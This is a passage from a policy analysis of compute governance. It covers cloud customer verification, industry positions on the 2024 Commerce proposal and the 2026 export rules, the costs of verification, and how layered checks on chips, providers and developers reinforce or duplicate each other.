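If every provider instead learned of the first refusal and acted on it, the customer would succeed only if the first provider missed the order, a 10 percent chance. Without sharing information, each of the ten providers would have to catch about 99 percent of dangerous orders to keep the risk that low. A shared record could therefore reduce the risk more than a moderate improvement in each company's screening.

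Under the November 2026 policy, approved screening tools will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so competitors don't have to exchange customer lists. Cloud providers could use the same arrangement, which would reduce the competition-law problem discussed earlier. It would work less well across borders. Mehta and Hopkins expect mistrust between the United States and China to make companies and governments less willing to share information about suspicious customers.

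Reports of refusals also don't solve the problem of orders split among several companies, because each company may see nothing worth reporting. Someone would have to combine records of orders that looked harmless on their own, and Zakaria and colleagues describe the methods for doing this as still new. Combining records should be easier for compute, because chip-hours reveal little about a customer's work, whereas a DNA sequence may itself be a trade secret.

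### Testing the companies that check

For most of its history, DNA screening relied on companies' own statements that they screened. Under the new policy, NIST will test both screening tools and suppliers by posing as an attacker. There is good reason for such testing, because consortium members' performance in the published test did not match what they had promised.

A cloud regulator could run a similar test inexpensively. Its staff could set up a company with hidden owners, ask several providers for 32,000 chips and see which ones investigated. The test could end before anyone signed a contract. Repeating it would measure how often providers detect a false identity, a figure that AI regulators lack.

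Such tests need steady funding. NIST's new duties depend on available funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford University says the agency has a great deal to do in a short time without knowing whether the money will arrive. A cloud rule that relied on an underfunded regulator would soon depend on providers' own assurances again.

### Limits of the comparison

None of these figures measures how many attacks screening has prevented. Serious attempts are so rare that a period without one is weak evidence that screening works. If they happened once every 20 years on average, the chance of none in the 17 years since the consortium began would be about 43 percent even if screening had no effect. The case for DNA screening, like the case for cloud oversight, rests on tests and on the reasoning for placing a checkpoint at the provider.

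The results of tests on sequences also don't apply to compute, because they measure how well software recognizes a physical product, and a cloud provider has no such product to examine. Evidence about customer checks, the other half of the process, applies more directly. Failures in those checks are a concern for cloud oversight, because a provider that can't read its customer's work has to rely on the customer's identity even more than a DNA company does.

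A frontier training run is easier to police than a dangerous DNA order because it requires a large order of computing power, while the DNA order can be small and cheap. A cloud provider can also cut off a customer it approved by mistake, whereas a DNA provider can only stop an order before shipping it.

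## Who supports cloud customer verification and why

In May 2023 Microsoft proposed that governments license the data centers behind the most powerful AI models and have their operators check customers. A year later Amazon objected to a US proposal that would have made cloud companies verify their foreign customers. Both companies are hyperscalers, so size alone doesn't explain their different positions. The two proposals also differed a great deal, and a company can accept customer checks in principle while rejecting a particular version.

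### Microsoft's plan for licensed data centers

Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) divides AI into three layers and proposes different rules for each. Existing laws would cover most applications, such as a bank's use of AI in lending. Developers of highly capable models would need a license and have to give notice of large training runs. Operators of the data centers used for those models would need a separate license, with conditions on cybersecurity, physical security and possibly export controls. Microsoft calls these data centers "an effective control point".

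The blueprint adapts the know-your-customer rule for banks into duties to know one's cloud, customers and content. A developer would have to know its cloud, which in practice means using a licensed data center. For sensitive uses, the company that deals directly with a customer would have to know who that customer is. The public would know from labels when AI had made a video or audio recording.

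Only the duty to know the customer matches what Egan and Heim call customer verification. Microsoft did not specify which company should collect which data, but it suggested that operators report compute use large enough to look like a major training run, so that a regulator could investigate. It accepted a compute threshold as a starting point but wanted to replace it soon with one based on capabilities, because better algorithms would make the compute threshold unreliable.

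Microsoft would have had to follow these rules itself. It had built a supercomputer in Iowa with more than 10,000 AI chips for the exclusive use of OpenAI, its close partner. The facility would have needed a license, and OpenAI would have been the customer.

### Objections to the 2024 proposal

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal applied to nearly all rented computing, not just AI data centers. Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024) counts 522 submissions. Some commenters asked Commerce to abandon the disclosure duties, while others wanted the rule to cover fewer products and providers.

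Many critics endorsed the goal of keeping foreign hackers off American servers without endorsing customer checks as the way to do it. In a joint letter published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), 11 trade associations support the goal but argue that hackers won't supply genuine identity documents. They cite a September 2023 report in which a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security concluded that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse.

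*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), by the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), adds the example of Volt Typhoon. This Chinese state-backed hacking group used valid accounts and stayed inside some victims' networks for at least five years.

This objection is strong against checks meant to stop hackers, who may need only one server and can pay for it with a stolen card. It is much weaker against a check on frontier training, because a $390 million order is too large to charge to a stolen card. Several critics also rely on the same advisory report, so their filings are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones would be.

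The associations preferred abuse-deterrence programs, in which a provider looks for suspicious behavior and responds quickly to incidents. The proposal would have exempted providers with an approved program from the identity checks. The Institute for Security and Technology also saw potential in this exemption (*IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation*, 2024), provided that Commerce specified what a program must contain and gave providers due process before revoking an exemption. Such programs may well catch more hackers than identity checks do. They would help less with AI oversight, because an unknown developer's training run breaks none of the provider's rules and looks like ordinary heavy use.

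Amazon objected partly on competitive grounds, saying the rule could drive customers to foreign clouds or to less secure machines of their own (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). It also said the rule would divert resources from more effective security work.

Google's position is harder to establish. In a May 2023 policy paper that Microsoft quotes with approval, Google recommended that existing regulators update their rules to cover AI, which neither supports nor rejects a check at the cloud. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, recommend cloud oversight as a complement to rules for models, but their research paper doesn't commit the company to that position.

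### Privacy and what the government may collect

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) supported the proposal's goal but argued that part of it would break federal law. The Stored Communications Act normally requires the government to obtain a subpoena, court order or warrant before a cloud company hands over customer records. The proposal would have skipped this step by requiring cloud companies to report on foreign customers who trained certain AI models. The trade associations raised the same legal question, and ITIF made a similar argument.

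CDT didn't think the duty to keep records violated the act. A lawful version could therefore require providers to verify customers and keep the results, which officials could obtain through legal process. This resembles the record-keeper role that Heim and colleagues proposed. It would give officials less warning of a training run, though, because they would need a reason to ask about a customer they might never have heard of.

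CDT warned that keeping foreign customers' details for two years after an account closed, as the proposal would have required, would attract hackers. CDT also expected many providers to keep copies of the passports that Americans would have to show to prove they weren't foreign. It wanted providers to destroy these copies promptly and to keep less information about foreigners for less time. The Consumer Choice Center (2024) opposed the proposal more broadly, because it would cover people who rent a server to store their own documents and photos.

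These privacy objections apply mainly to checks on ordinary users. Under a rule for customers who rent 32,000 chips, cloud providers would collect few passports, mostly from company directors and major owners.

ITIF also rejected the comparison with banks. A bank sees the content of a transaction, so investigators can learn something useful from its reports of suspicious activity, whereas a cloud company generally can't see what its customer is doing. This is a good argument against asking providers to judge whether a model is dangerous. But banks also have to report large cash transactions based on the amount alone, and a cloud provider can measure how much compute a customer uses.

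That distinction also helps resolve an apparent conflict over what providers can see. Microsoft had suggested that operators could report large training runs, but the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents mostly small and medium-sized web hosts, clouds and data centers, told Commerce that providers had no way of knowing when a customer was training an AI model. They can both be right, because Microsoft was describing how much computing a customer uses and the coalition was describing what the customer uses it for. However, the coalition's claim is too broad for providers that analyze power use and network traffic.

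As a fallback, the coalition wanted to let providers rely on customers' statements about their AI models. This would have protected honest providers from being punished when a customer lied, but it would have turned third-party reporting back into self-reporting.

### The cost of checking customers

Commerce estimated that one customer review would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition compared that cost with the $500 to $4,500 per review reported in a 2022 survey of global banks, which is about 13 to 115 times as much. The coalition also reported one member's estimate that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a program.

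The bank figures are probably too high for most cloud accounts. Nearly all the banks surveyed had between 500 and 3,000 full-time employees on customer checks, and most did 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month. That is about 0.7 to 8 reviews per employee each month, so the reviews were probably far more elaborate than a web host would need. The $1 million estimate comes from a company that opposed the rule, but it is plausible for a business whose sign-up system has never handled identity documents.

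The effect on competition depends on how much of the cost is fixed:

cost per customer = fixed cost ÷ number of customers + cost of one review

If a small provider with 1,000 customers and a large one with a million each had to spend $1 million on a verification system, it would cost the small provider $1,000 per customer and the large one $1. In practice the large provider would spend more, so the example exaggerates its advantage.

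| Cost of one review | Small provider, per customer | Large provider, per customer | Large provider, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $39 | $1,039 | $40 | $40 million |
| $500 | $1,500 | $501 | $501 million |

At Commerce's price, the small provider pays 26 times as much per customer as the large one. At the lowest bank price, it pays only three times as much, because the review costs both providers the same and makes up a third of the small provider's cost instead of about 4 percent. The coalition's two cost arguments therefore conflict, because a more expensive review reduces the large provider's relative advantage and gives it more reason to oppose the rule too.

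A size threshold would leave each provider with few customers to check. In the earlier example of a country with 12 providers, each of the two largest could have at most 31 customers renting 32,000 chips, and the smallest providers would have none. Even at $4,500 per review, checking all 31 would cost a provider about $140,000 on top of the fixed $1 million. A medium-sized provider with three such customers would spend about $340,000 on each, including the fixed cost, which is less than 0.1 percent of a $390 million contract.

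Commerce had considered the burden on some small companies. According to Miller & Chevalier, a law firm, resellers could have used the identification program of the provider whose services they sold. This would have saved a reseller most of the fixed cost but made it more dependent on a larger company that may compete with it.

### Public interest and self-interest

Companies may support customer checks because they believe the checks will prevent harm, or because they expect to gain. In 2023, the blog Interconnected named Microsoft and OpenAI as promoters of the checks and warned of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to their own advantage. The largest cloud providers already have large compliance departments because they serve banks, so new duties would burden newcomers more. The author still supported the checks, partly because they would spare AI startups the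 same work.

Each explanation makes predictions that the record can test:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Public interest | Companies accept rules that cost them money if they think the rules reduce danger |
| Fixed costs | Large clouds support checks and small clouds oppose them |
| Liability | Companies want precise duties and legal protection if they follow them |
| Shifting duties | Companies at each layer prefer rules for a different layer |

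Microsoft's blueprint fits the first two predictions equally well. A licensing regime would have cost Microsoft money, but it would also have made it harder for competitors to enter a market that Microsoft already led. The blueprint fits less well with the idea of shifting duties, because Microsoft asked for licenses for both models and data centers, and it has businesses in both. The blueprint did say that applications needed few new laws, which would have helped Microsoft's own software business as well as its customers'.

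The small clouds opposed the 2024 proposal, as the fixed-cost explanation predicts, but so did Amazon. Amazon may have objected because the rule would have applied to American providers and their foreign resellers but not to independent foreign clouds. It might have gained customers from small American rivals while losing others to companies abroad. If so, a large cloud should support checks that apply to all its competitors and oppose checks that exempt some of them.

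This version of the self-interest explanation is more plausible but harder to disprove, because almost any position benefits a company in some way. Companies' comments on the November 2026 remote-access rule may offer another test, because the rule covers data centers abroad and exempts those in the United States. A cloud provider that operates only in the United States should support the rule, while the hyperscalers, which have data centers both in the United States and abroad, could support or oppose it.

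The evidence for the liability explanation is more consistent. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked for safe harbors, which protect a company from punishment if it follows specified steps. ITIF pointed out that banks, unlike cloud companies, have such protection when they report customers. Friedman (2024), in *BSA Submits Comments on Commerce's Rulemaking, Addresses Foreign Ownership*, reports that the software trade group BSA wanted a more targeted rule with lower costs, which suggests that it could have accepted some version. But a company acting in the public interest would also want clear duties, so these requests don't show selfish motives.

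### Why chipmakers changed their position

Chipmakers only partly fit the idea that companies support rules that put duties on others. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed mandatory chip tracking in March 2026, as that idea would suggest. But in July 2026 Nvidia warned that planned limits aimed at remote access could also have "a material impact on our business", according to a Reuters report in The Standard. A rule that stops a data center in Malaysia from serving Chinese customers reduces the number of chips it needs to buy, so Nvidia can lose sales even when the duty falls on the cloud provider.

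By November 30 Nvidia had changed its position. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the company was applying the new remote-access rule worldwide and supported legislation to write it into law. Such a law would settle doubts about Commerce's authority to regulate rented computing power. Nvidia also created a chief compliance officer position that will report to the chief executive and the board.

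Nvidia said protecting national security was a core priority, but the timing suggests that political pressure mattered more. The rule was already in force, so Nvidia had much less to lose by supporting a law to back it than by supporting the rule in July. Nvidia's chief executive was due to answer questions from congressional committees that week about whether its chips had reached China, and several lawmakers wanted to add stricter measures to the annual defense bill. One of these measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules, which could make it harder for a future administration to loosen limits on Nvidia's sales to China.

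Nvidia also had little revenue left to lose from limits on direct sales, because its revenue from Chinese data centers was close to zero by August. Whatever its motive, Nvidia's support is useful to the government, because a supplier that has publicly endorsed the rule will find it harder to challenge the rule in court.

### How much weight to give the support

Some supporters have no obvious commercial stake. In a letter to *Issues in Science and Technology*, the Center for a New American Security fellow notes that both the Trump and Biden administrations proposed customer verification. The letter responds to Asad Ramzanali's article *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, which also proposes it. The article argues for more competition in the cloud market, so its support for customer checks is unlikely to be an attempt to protect the hyperscalers. CDT's criticism deserves similar weight, because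 CDT doesn't sell cloud services and shared the proposal's goal.

A company's support for customer checks is better evidence that they are practical than that they work. Microsoft runs data centers and knows what it can measure there, so its willingness to report large training runs is some evidence that operators can recognize them. It knows much less about how many dangerous developers would avoid licensed data centers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition similarly complained that, more than three years after the 2021 order, the government had published no reliable data on how much harm identity checks would prevent. The trade associations' case for abuse-deterrence programs has the same weakness, since their letter relies on the advisory committee's judgment and cites no trial comparing those programs with identity checks.

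Most objections to the identity checks in the 2024 proposal concerned small accounts, everyday internet services or the difference between American and foreign customers, so the widespread opposition isn't strong evidence against using the cloud as a checkpoint. A rule that covered only the largest compute customers, whatever their nationality, would avoid much of this criticism. It would not resolve the objection that customers might leave for foreign clouds, or remove the legal limits on sending their records to the government without a subpoena.

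A better test of a hyperscaler's motives would be whether it accepts the same reporting for its own training runs. If it reported only its customers' runs, it would gain an advantage over developers that rent from it. Microsoft's blueprint, as written, passes this test. It would require any company developing a highly capable model to give advance notice of large training runs, and any such company that built its own data center to meet the same licensing standards as a cloud company.

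## Whether several checkpoints reinforce or duplicate each other

Microsoft's 2023 blueprint proposed requiring licenses for both AI developers and the data centers they use. Every extra checkpoint costs money, so it is worth adding only if it catches violations that the existing ones miss.

### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose a cloud check catches 60 percent of violations and an audit of developers catches 50 percent. Their combined result depends on how often they catch the same ones:

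combined detection = cloud check + developer audit − violations that both catch

In this example, the cloud check catches 60 percent of violations and the audit catches 50 percent. The two are independent if the audit is equally likely to catch a violation whether or not the cloud check found it. Both then catch the same 30 percent (0.6 × 0.5), and together they catch 80 percent. If the audit finds only what the cloud check has already found, the total stays at 60 percent. If the audit is best at catching what the cloud check misses, the total could reach 100 percent.

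Two checks therefore duplicate each other when they catch the same violations, and reinforce each other when one catches what the other misses. The audit contributes the share of violations that it alone catches, which is 20 percent if the two checks are independent and zero if they overlap fully.

More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of two checks wrongly flags 5 percent of 600 honest customers, a regulator that follows up every flag will investigate about 58 of them, compared with 30 with a single check. If it investigates only customers that both checks flag, it will have one or two false alarms but catch just 30 percent of violations.

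The order of the checks also matters. Several proposals would use an easy check first and send inspectors only when something looks wrong. The inspectors can then confirm or dismiss a suspicion, but they won't find violations that the first check missed. To detect more violations, the regulator also has to send inspectors to some sites that passed.

These rates hold only if violators don't react to the checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) assumes that they do react, and judges a system by the route on which a violator is least likely to get caught. If checks catch 80 percent of violators who rent chips and 30 percent of those who own them, a violator that can do either will buy chips, and raising the rate for rented chips to 95 percent won't change its decision.

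Switching from renting chips to buying them is expensive. At the $30,000 per chip that Chinese universities paid, 32,000 chips would cost $960 million, compared with about $390 million to rent them for 90 days. Stronger cloud checks can still stop a violator that can't afford to buy. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their rule leaves out such costs.

### What makes two checks independent

Checks are more likely to be independent if they use different data. A chip seller that reviews how a data center checks its customers under the November 2026 export rule may read the same ownership documents as the data center, so one good forgery would deceive both. An electricity meter gives the regulator data that the forger would have to falsify separately.

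Checkpoints should also rely on different people. Reports from Google's cloud division and Google DeepMind come from two offices, but the same parent company controls both.

Checks that use different data from different reporters can still miss the same projects. For example, a secret group that runs its own chips files no developer declaration and receives no invoice from a cloud provider.

A criminal case from 2026 shows how two checks can fail together. Prosecutors accuse three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar, the scheme involved replacing smuggled servers with dummies that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The stickers would have matched the inventory list, because the same people had prepared both.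 Avellar recommends testing whether the equipment works. A timed location signal would also have helped, since a dummy server can't respond to one.

### A reconciliation with invented figures

Regulators can use independent records most directly by checking whether they add up. All the figures in this example are invented.

Sellers report delivering 100,000 AI chips to a country, and data centers there report 82,000 installed. Shipping, warehouse and repair records account for 15,000 of the other 18,000, which leaves 3,000 that nobody can find. At the speed used in the earlier training examples, 3,000 chips could perform about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, nearly four times the EU's threshold.

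The 82,000 installed chips provide about 718 million chip-hours a year (82,000 × 8,760 hours). The regulator compares this with what the owners say the chips did:

| Use of the installed chips | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Billed to customers | 430 |
| Used by the owners themselves | 160 |
| Idle or under repair | 90 |
| Unexplained | 38 |
| Total | 718 |

The unexplained hours would be enough for about 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. They may have an innocent explanation, such as chips that arrived halfway through the year. The idle hours also need checking, because an owner could hide a training run by reporting it as idle time, much as companies in Ecuador hid profit under "Other Administrative Costs". Power readings would help, since busy chips draw more electricity than idle ones.

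In the last comparison, a single developer declares a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, while its provider's records allow for 10^26. Egan and Heim expect a project to use two to four times the compute of its final training run, so this gap isn't suspicious in itself. If the records allowed for 10^27, the regulator would have good reason to ask about the rest. If they allowed for only 3 × 10^25, the developer probably used another provider or its own chips, and the regulator would have discovered a source of compute it didn't know about.

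No single body needs all of this information:

| Body | Data it needs | Who supplies them |
|---|---|---|
| Export authority | Chips delivered, with serial numbers and buyers | Chip sellers |
| Chip registry | Current owner, site and condition of each chip | Chip owners |
| Cloud regulator | Chip-hours billed, used internally and idle; names of the largest customers | Compute providers |
| AI regulator | Size, date and purpose of each large training run; test results | Developers |
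| Reconciliation office | Totals for each company, and details only when they don't match | The four bodies above |

The United States doesn't yet have the data for the first subtraction. BIS knows the quantities in license applications and export filings, but Avellar points out that these show cumulative shipments, not a data center's current inventory. The general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. The VEU program for data centers required them, along with reports twice a year, until BIS abolished it in November 2026.

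Epoch AI has tried something similar worldwide using public information. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but located only about 3 million, or 15 percent of the total, in particular facilities. It looked only for large, visible data centers, so a government with legal powers should do better.

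Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. A tenth of the 3.36 million would be enough for ten clusters of 32,000 chips.

### Chains and backups

Researchers have combined checks in two ways. In a chain, the checks depend on each other, so all of them have to work. Backup checks look for the same violation separately, so only one has to catch it.

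Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a chain that links the chip, the data center and the supply chain:

1. Governments follow new chips from the factory and keep a directory of their owners.
2. Each chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory and records a short digital fingerprint of it.
3. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate results.
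4. Inspectors choose chips from the directory at random, read their fingerprints and ask for the matching transcripts.
5. A computer cluster that both sides trust repeats parts of the training to confirm that the transcripts are genuine.

An owner could keep some chips out of the sample without the directory, and inspectors could learn nothing about a chip's past without the fingerprints. If the directory, the fingerprints and the transcripts each had an independent 90 percent chance of working, the system, which needs all three, would work only about 73 percent of the time.

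In return, the chain needs few inspections when the compute limit is high. For an owner with 100,000 chips and a limit of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, Shavit calculates that inspectors would have to examine about 60 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a violation within 30 days, if the training run used at least twice the limit. For a limit the size of GPT-3's training run, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, they would have to examine 24,300 chips a year. Several owners could also contribute a few chips each to a joint run, so an international inspectorate might have to treat all the world's chips as one stock.

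The transcript is the weakest part of the chain. Shavit calls for more research on detecting fake transcripts, because existing methods rely on rules of thumb and other researchers have found ways around them.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) makes an even stronger claim about dependence. It calls for governments to be able to pause large training runs worldwide, and compares hardware limits, tracking and regulation to the legs of a tripod that is liable to collapse if one is missing. Such dependence is plausible for a worldwide pause, which a single secret run could defeat. It is less convincing for domestic oversight, where learning about most large training runs is better than learning about none. The paper also concedes that some of the hardware mechanisms aren't ready to deploy.

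Baker and colleagues combine both designs. They divide verification into four tasks: confirming that developers describe their work accurately, testing whether that work follows the rules, accounting for all the computing in known data centers, and looking for hidden ones. A violator needs to defeat only one task, so the tasks form a chain. For each task, the paper proposes up to six backups:

- security features inside the chips
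- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The paper calls these six layers "largely independent", which is reasonable for a power sensor and a whistleblower but more doubtful for whistleblowers and interviews, because a small group of loyal employees could defeat both. Nobody has measured the overlap. The paper states that it is a working paper and has not yet gone through formal peer review.

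### What researchers consider ready

| Source | Ready or nearly ready | Still needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Better chip tracking, practice inspections | Reliable detection of fake training transcripts |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programs; other personnel-based checks need little preparation | Robust chip features, data-reading devices and sensors |
| Ansari | Cloud billing records, site inspections, export controls; customer verification and chip registries soon | Compute meters in chips, proof of training |
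| Avellar | Ten checks that governments could introduce within about a year, including inspections and customer verification | Accreditation of outside auditors |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Tracking new chips | Finding small hidden data centers |

Avellar calls enhanced customer verification "established", while Ansari considers it one step less ready, partly because they discuss different companies. Avellar mainly describes checks by chip exporters, which already have to look into their buyers, whereas Ansari describes cloud providers, which would have to coordinate to catch a customer that divides its work among them. One of Avellar's ten checks is an audit of how much computing power cloud providers supply to customers, which the second step of the reconciliation requires. This audit is new, and Avellar rates its effectiveness as medium.

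The tools that would reveal the most are generally the least mature. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) similarly concludes that most plans to stop dangerous AI work rely on technology that is far from ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests giving inspectors more physical access until the technology is available. A company may accept this under domestic law, but getting rival states to agree to it is much harder.

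Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, but only two include customer verification by compute providers. This is weaker evidence against the cloud checkpoint than it seems, because a government that breaks a treaty can order its own cloud companies to lie, whereas a domestic regulator can punish a company that lies. Ansari accordingly rates cloud billing records a strong fit for domestic regulation but of limited use for treaties.

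### The case against adding layers

Some layers of oversight duplicate each other. From January 2027, a developer may have to report the same incident to California, New York and the EU, each with its own deadline. All three reports come from the same company and rest on the same facts, so the second and third add paperwork without raising the chance of catching a lie. A common form that every agency accepts would remove most of this burden. A cloud provider's report would not be redundant, because it comes from a different company.

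Several checks can also catch fewer violations than a single check if each checker relies on the others. In the earlier example, the cloud check caught 60 percent of violations and the audit caught 50 percent. If the provider and the auditor each became less careful because the other was also looking, and their rates fell to 35 and 30 percent, together they would catch about 55 percent, less than the cloud check originally caught alone.

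Avellar explains that Nvidia and server makers aren't responsible for what happens after a distributor resells their chips, unless they know that the reseller plans to divert them. They must ask questions when they see warning signs, but the law can still encourage each company in a long chain of sales to leave the difficult questions to the next.

The remedy is to give every company its own duty and penalty. Baker and colleagues suggest using reports to assign blame when a customer breaks the rules on a provider's machines. A provider that reports the violation implicates the customer, while one that should have noticed but didn't report it brings suspicion on itself. Regulators could also send test customers to each company separately, as NIST will do with DNA suppliers.

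Sharing data also increases the risk of a breach. If four agencies each hold a copy of the same file and each has a 2 percent chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is almost 8 percent. The combined file would be more valuable to a thief than any of its parts, because it would show where the chips are, who uses them and when a large training run is under way.

Baker and colleagues consider information about who owns chips much less sensitive than information about what developers do with them, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A reconciliation can also start with totals, which reveal little, and the office would ask for customer names only if the totals didn't match.

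Publishing the methods may also help violators. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that work on verification could guide evaders. Shavit recommends that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

### Definitions that don't match

Different units are a serious practical obstacle to reconciling figures from different checkpoints. Developer laws use FLOP, export rules use TPP (a measure of processing power), and invoices use chip-hours. An official can't convert TPP into FLOP without knowing how long the chips ran and how efficiently.

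Two conversions from chip-hours to FLOP can differ by nearly a factor of two, as the earlier estimates for a 10^26 FLOP training run showed. A provider might count 69 million chip-hours as 10^26 FLOP, but under the assumptions that Heim and colleagues used, they come to only about 5.3 × 10^25. The whole gap between the declared 5 × 10^25 and the provider's 10^26 could therefore come from the conversion, even if nobody is hiding anything.

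Resale can also inflate the totals. Suppose a neocloud rents 60 million chip-hours to Microsoft, which rents them to its own customers. If both companies report these hours as billed, the total counts them twice and rises from 430 million to 490 million. Reported uses then add up to 740 million chip-hours, more than the chips could have provided, which hides the 38 million unexplained hours.

A regulator can solve both problems if it has everyone report chip-hours and chip models, does the conversion itself, and counts each hour once, at the company that runs the machines. Resellers would report their customers separately. These rules are easy to write before reporting begins but hard to introduce after each agency has built its own database.

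### When every layer misses the same actor

The strongest argument against relying on layers is that several checks can all miss the same people while appearing to cover everyone. Suppose 10 percent of violations involve chips that appear in no sales record, no cloud and no declaration. The two independent checks would then catch 80 percent of the other violations, or 72 percent of the total. A third independent check that caught 50 percent of those other violations would raise the total to 81 percent, but adding more checks of this kind could never raise it above 90 percent. That limit would fall as violators learned where the gap was.

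Koopmanschap and Barten expect this gap to grow. As the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls, governments can keep tracking each new chip, but small hidden data centers become harder to find. Satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Ansari warns that proposals that ignore deliberate evasion can create false confidence and delay better methods.

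Defenders of layering can reply that reconciling the records reveals part of the gap, as in the example, where it turned up 3,000 missing chips that no single agency would have noticed. But it can't reveal chips that never entered the sales records, such as those from an undeclared factory. To find those, a government needs sources that don't depend on the official count, such as whistleblowers, intelligence and financial investigations. It should also publish an estimate of how many chips its records miss, so that officials don't assume complete paperwork accounts for every chip.

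### The pairs that add most

| Pair of checks | What the combination adds | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and providers' records | Reveals chips that no provider reports | Chips missing from the sales records |
| Providers' records and developers' declarations | Tests the declared size of a training run and explains its purpose | Groups that own their chips and declare nothing |
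| Chip sales and developers' declarations | Limits what a small or medium-sized owner can plausibly claim | How a very large owner divides its computing |
| Location checks and customer checks | Shows both where a chip is and who rents it | Disconnected chips that their owner uses |
| A developer's declarations and its own cloud division's records | Allows a comparison of internal records | Anything the company's management agrees to hide |

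Chip sales data and cloud providers' records are the most valuable pair for finding unknown developers. A secret group that rents 32,000 chips appears in a provider's records, and one that buys them creates a gap between the number of chips sold and the number installed. Developers' declarations don't help in either case, because a secret group won't make one.

For developers the government already knows, cloud providers' records and developers' own declarations work best together, because the provider measures how much compute is used and the developer explains what it is for. This pair also costs relatively little, since providers already keep billing records.

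Neither pair works well for a company such as Google that trains models on its own machines. The government needs evidence that is outside management's control, and chip delivery records alone give only an upper limit on the computing the company could have used, which is too high to settle much. An outside auditor with access to the machines' usage logs and power readings would add more, especially if employees could report missing records without risking their jobs.
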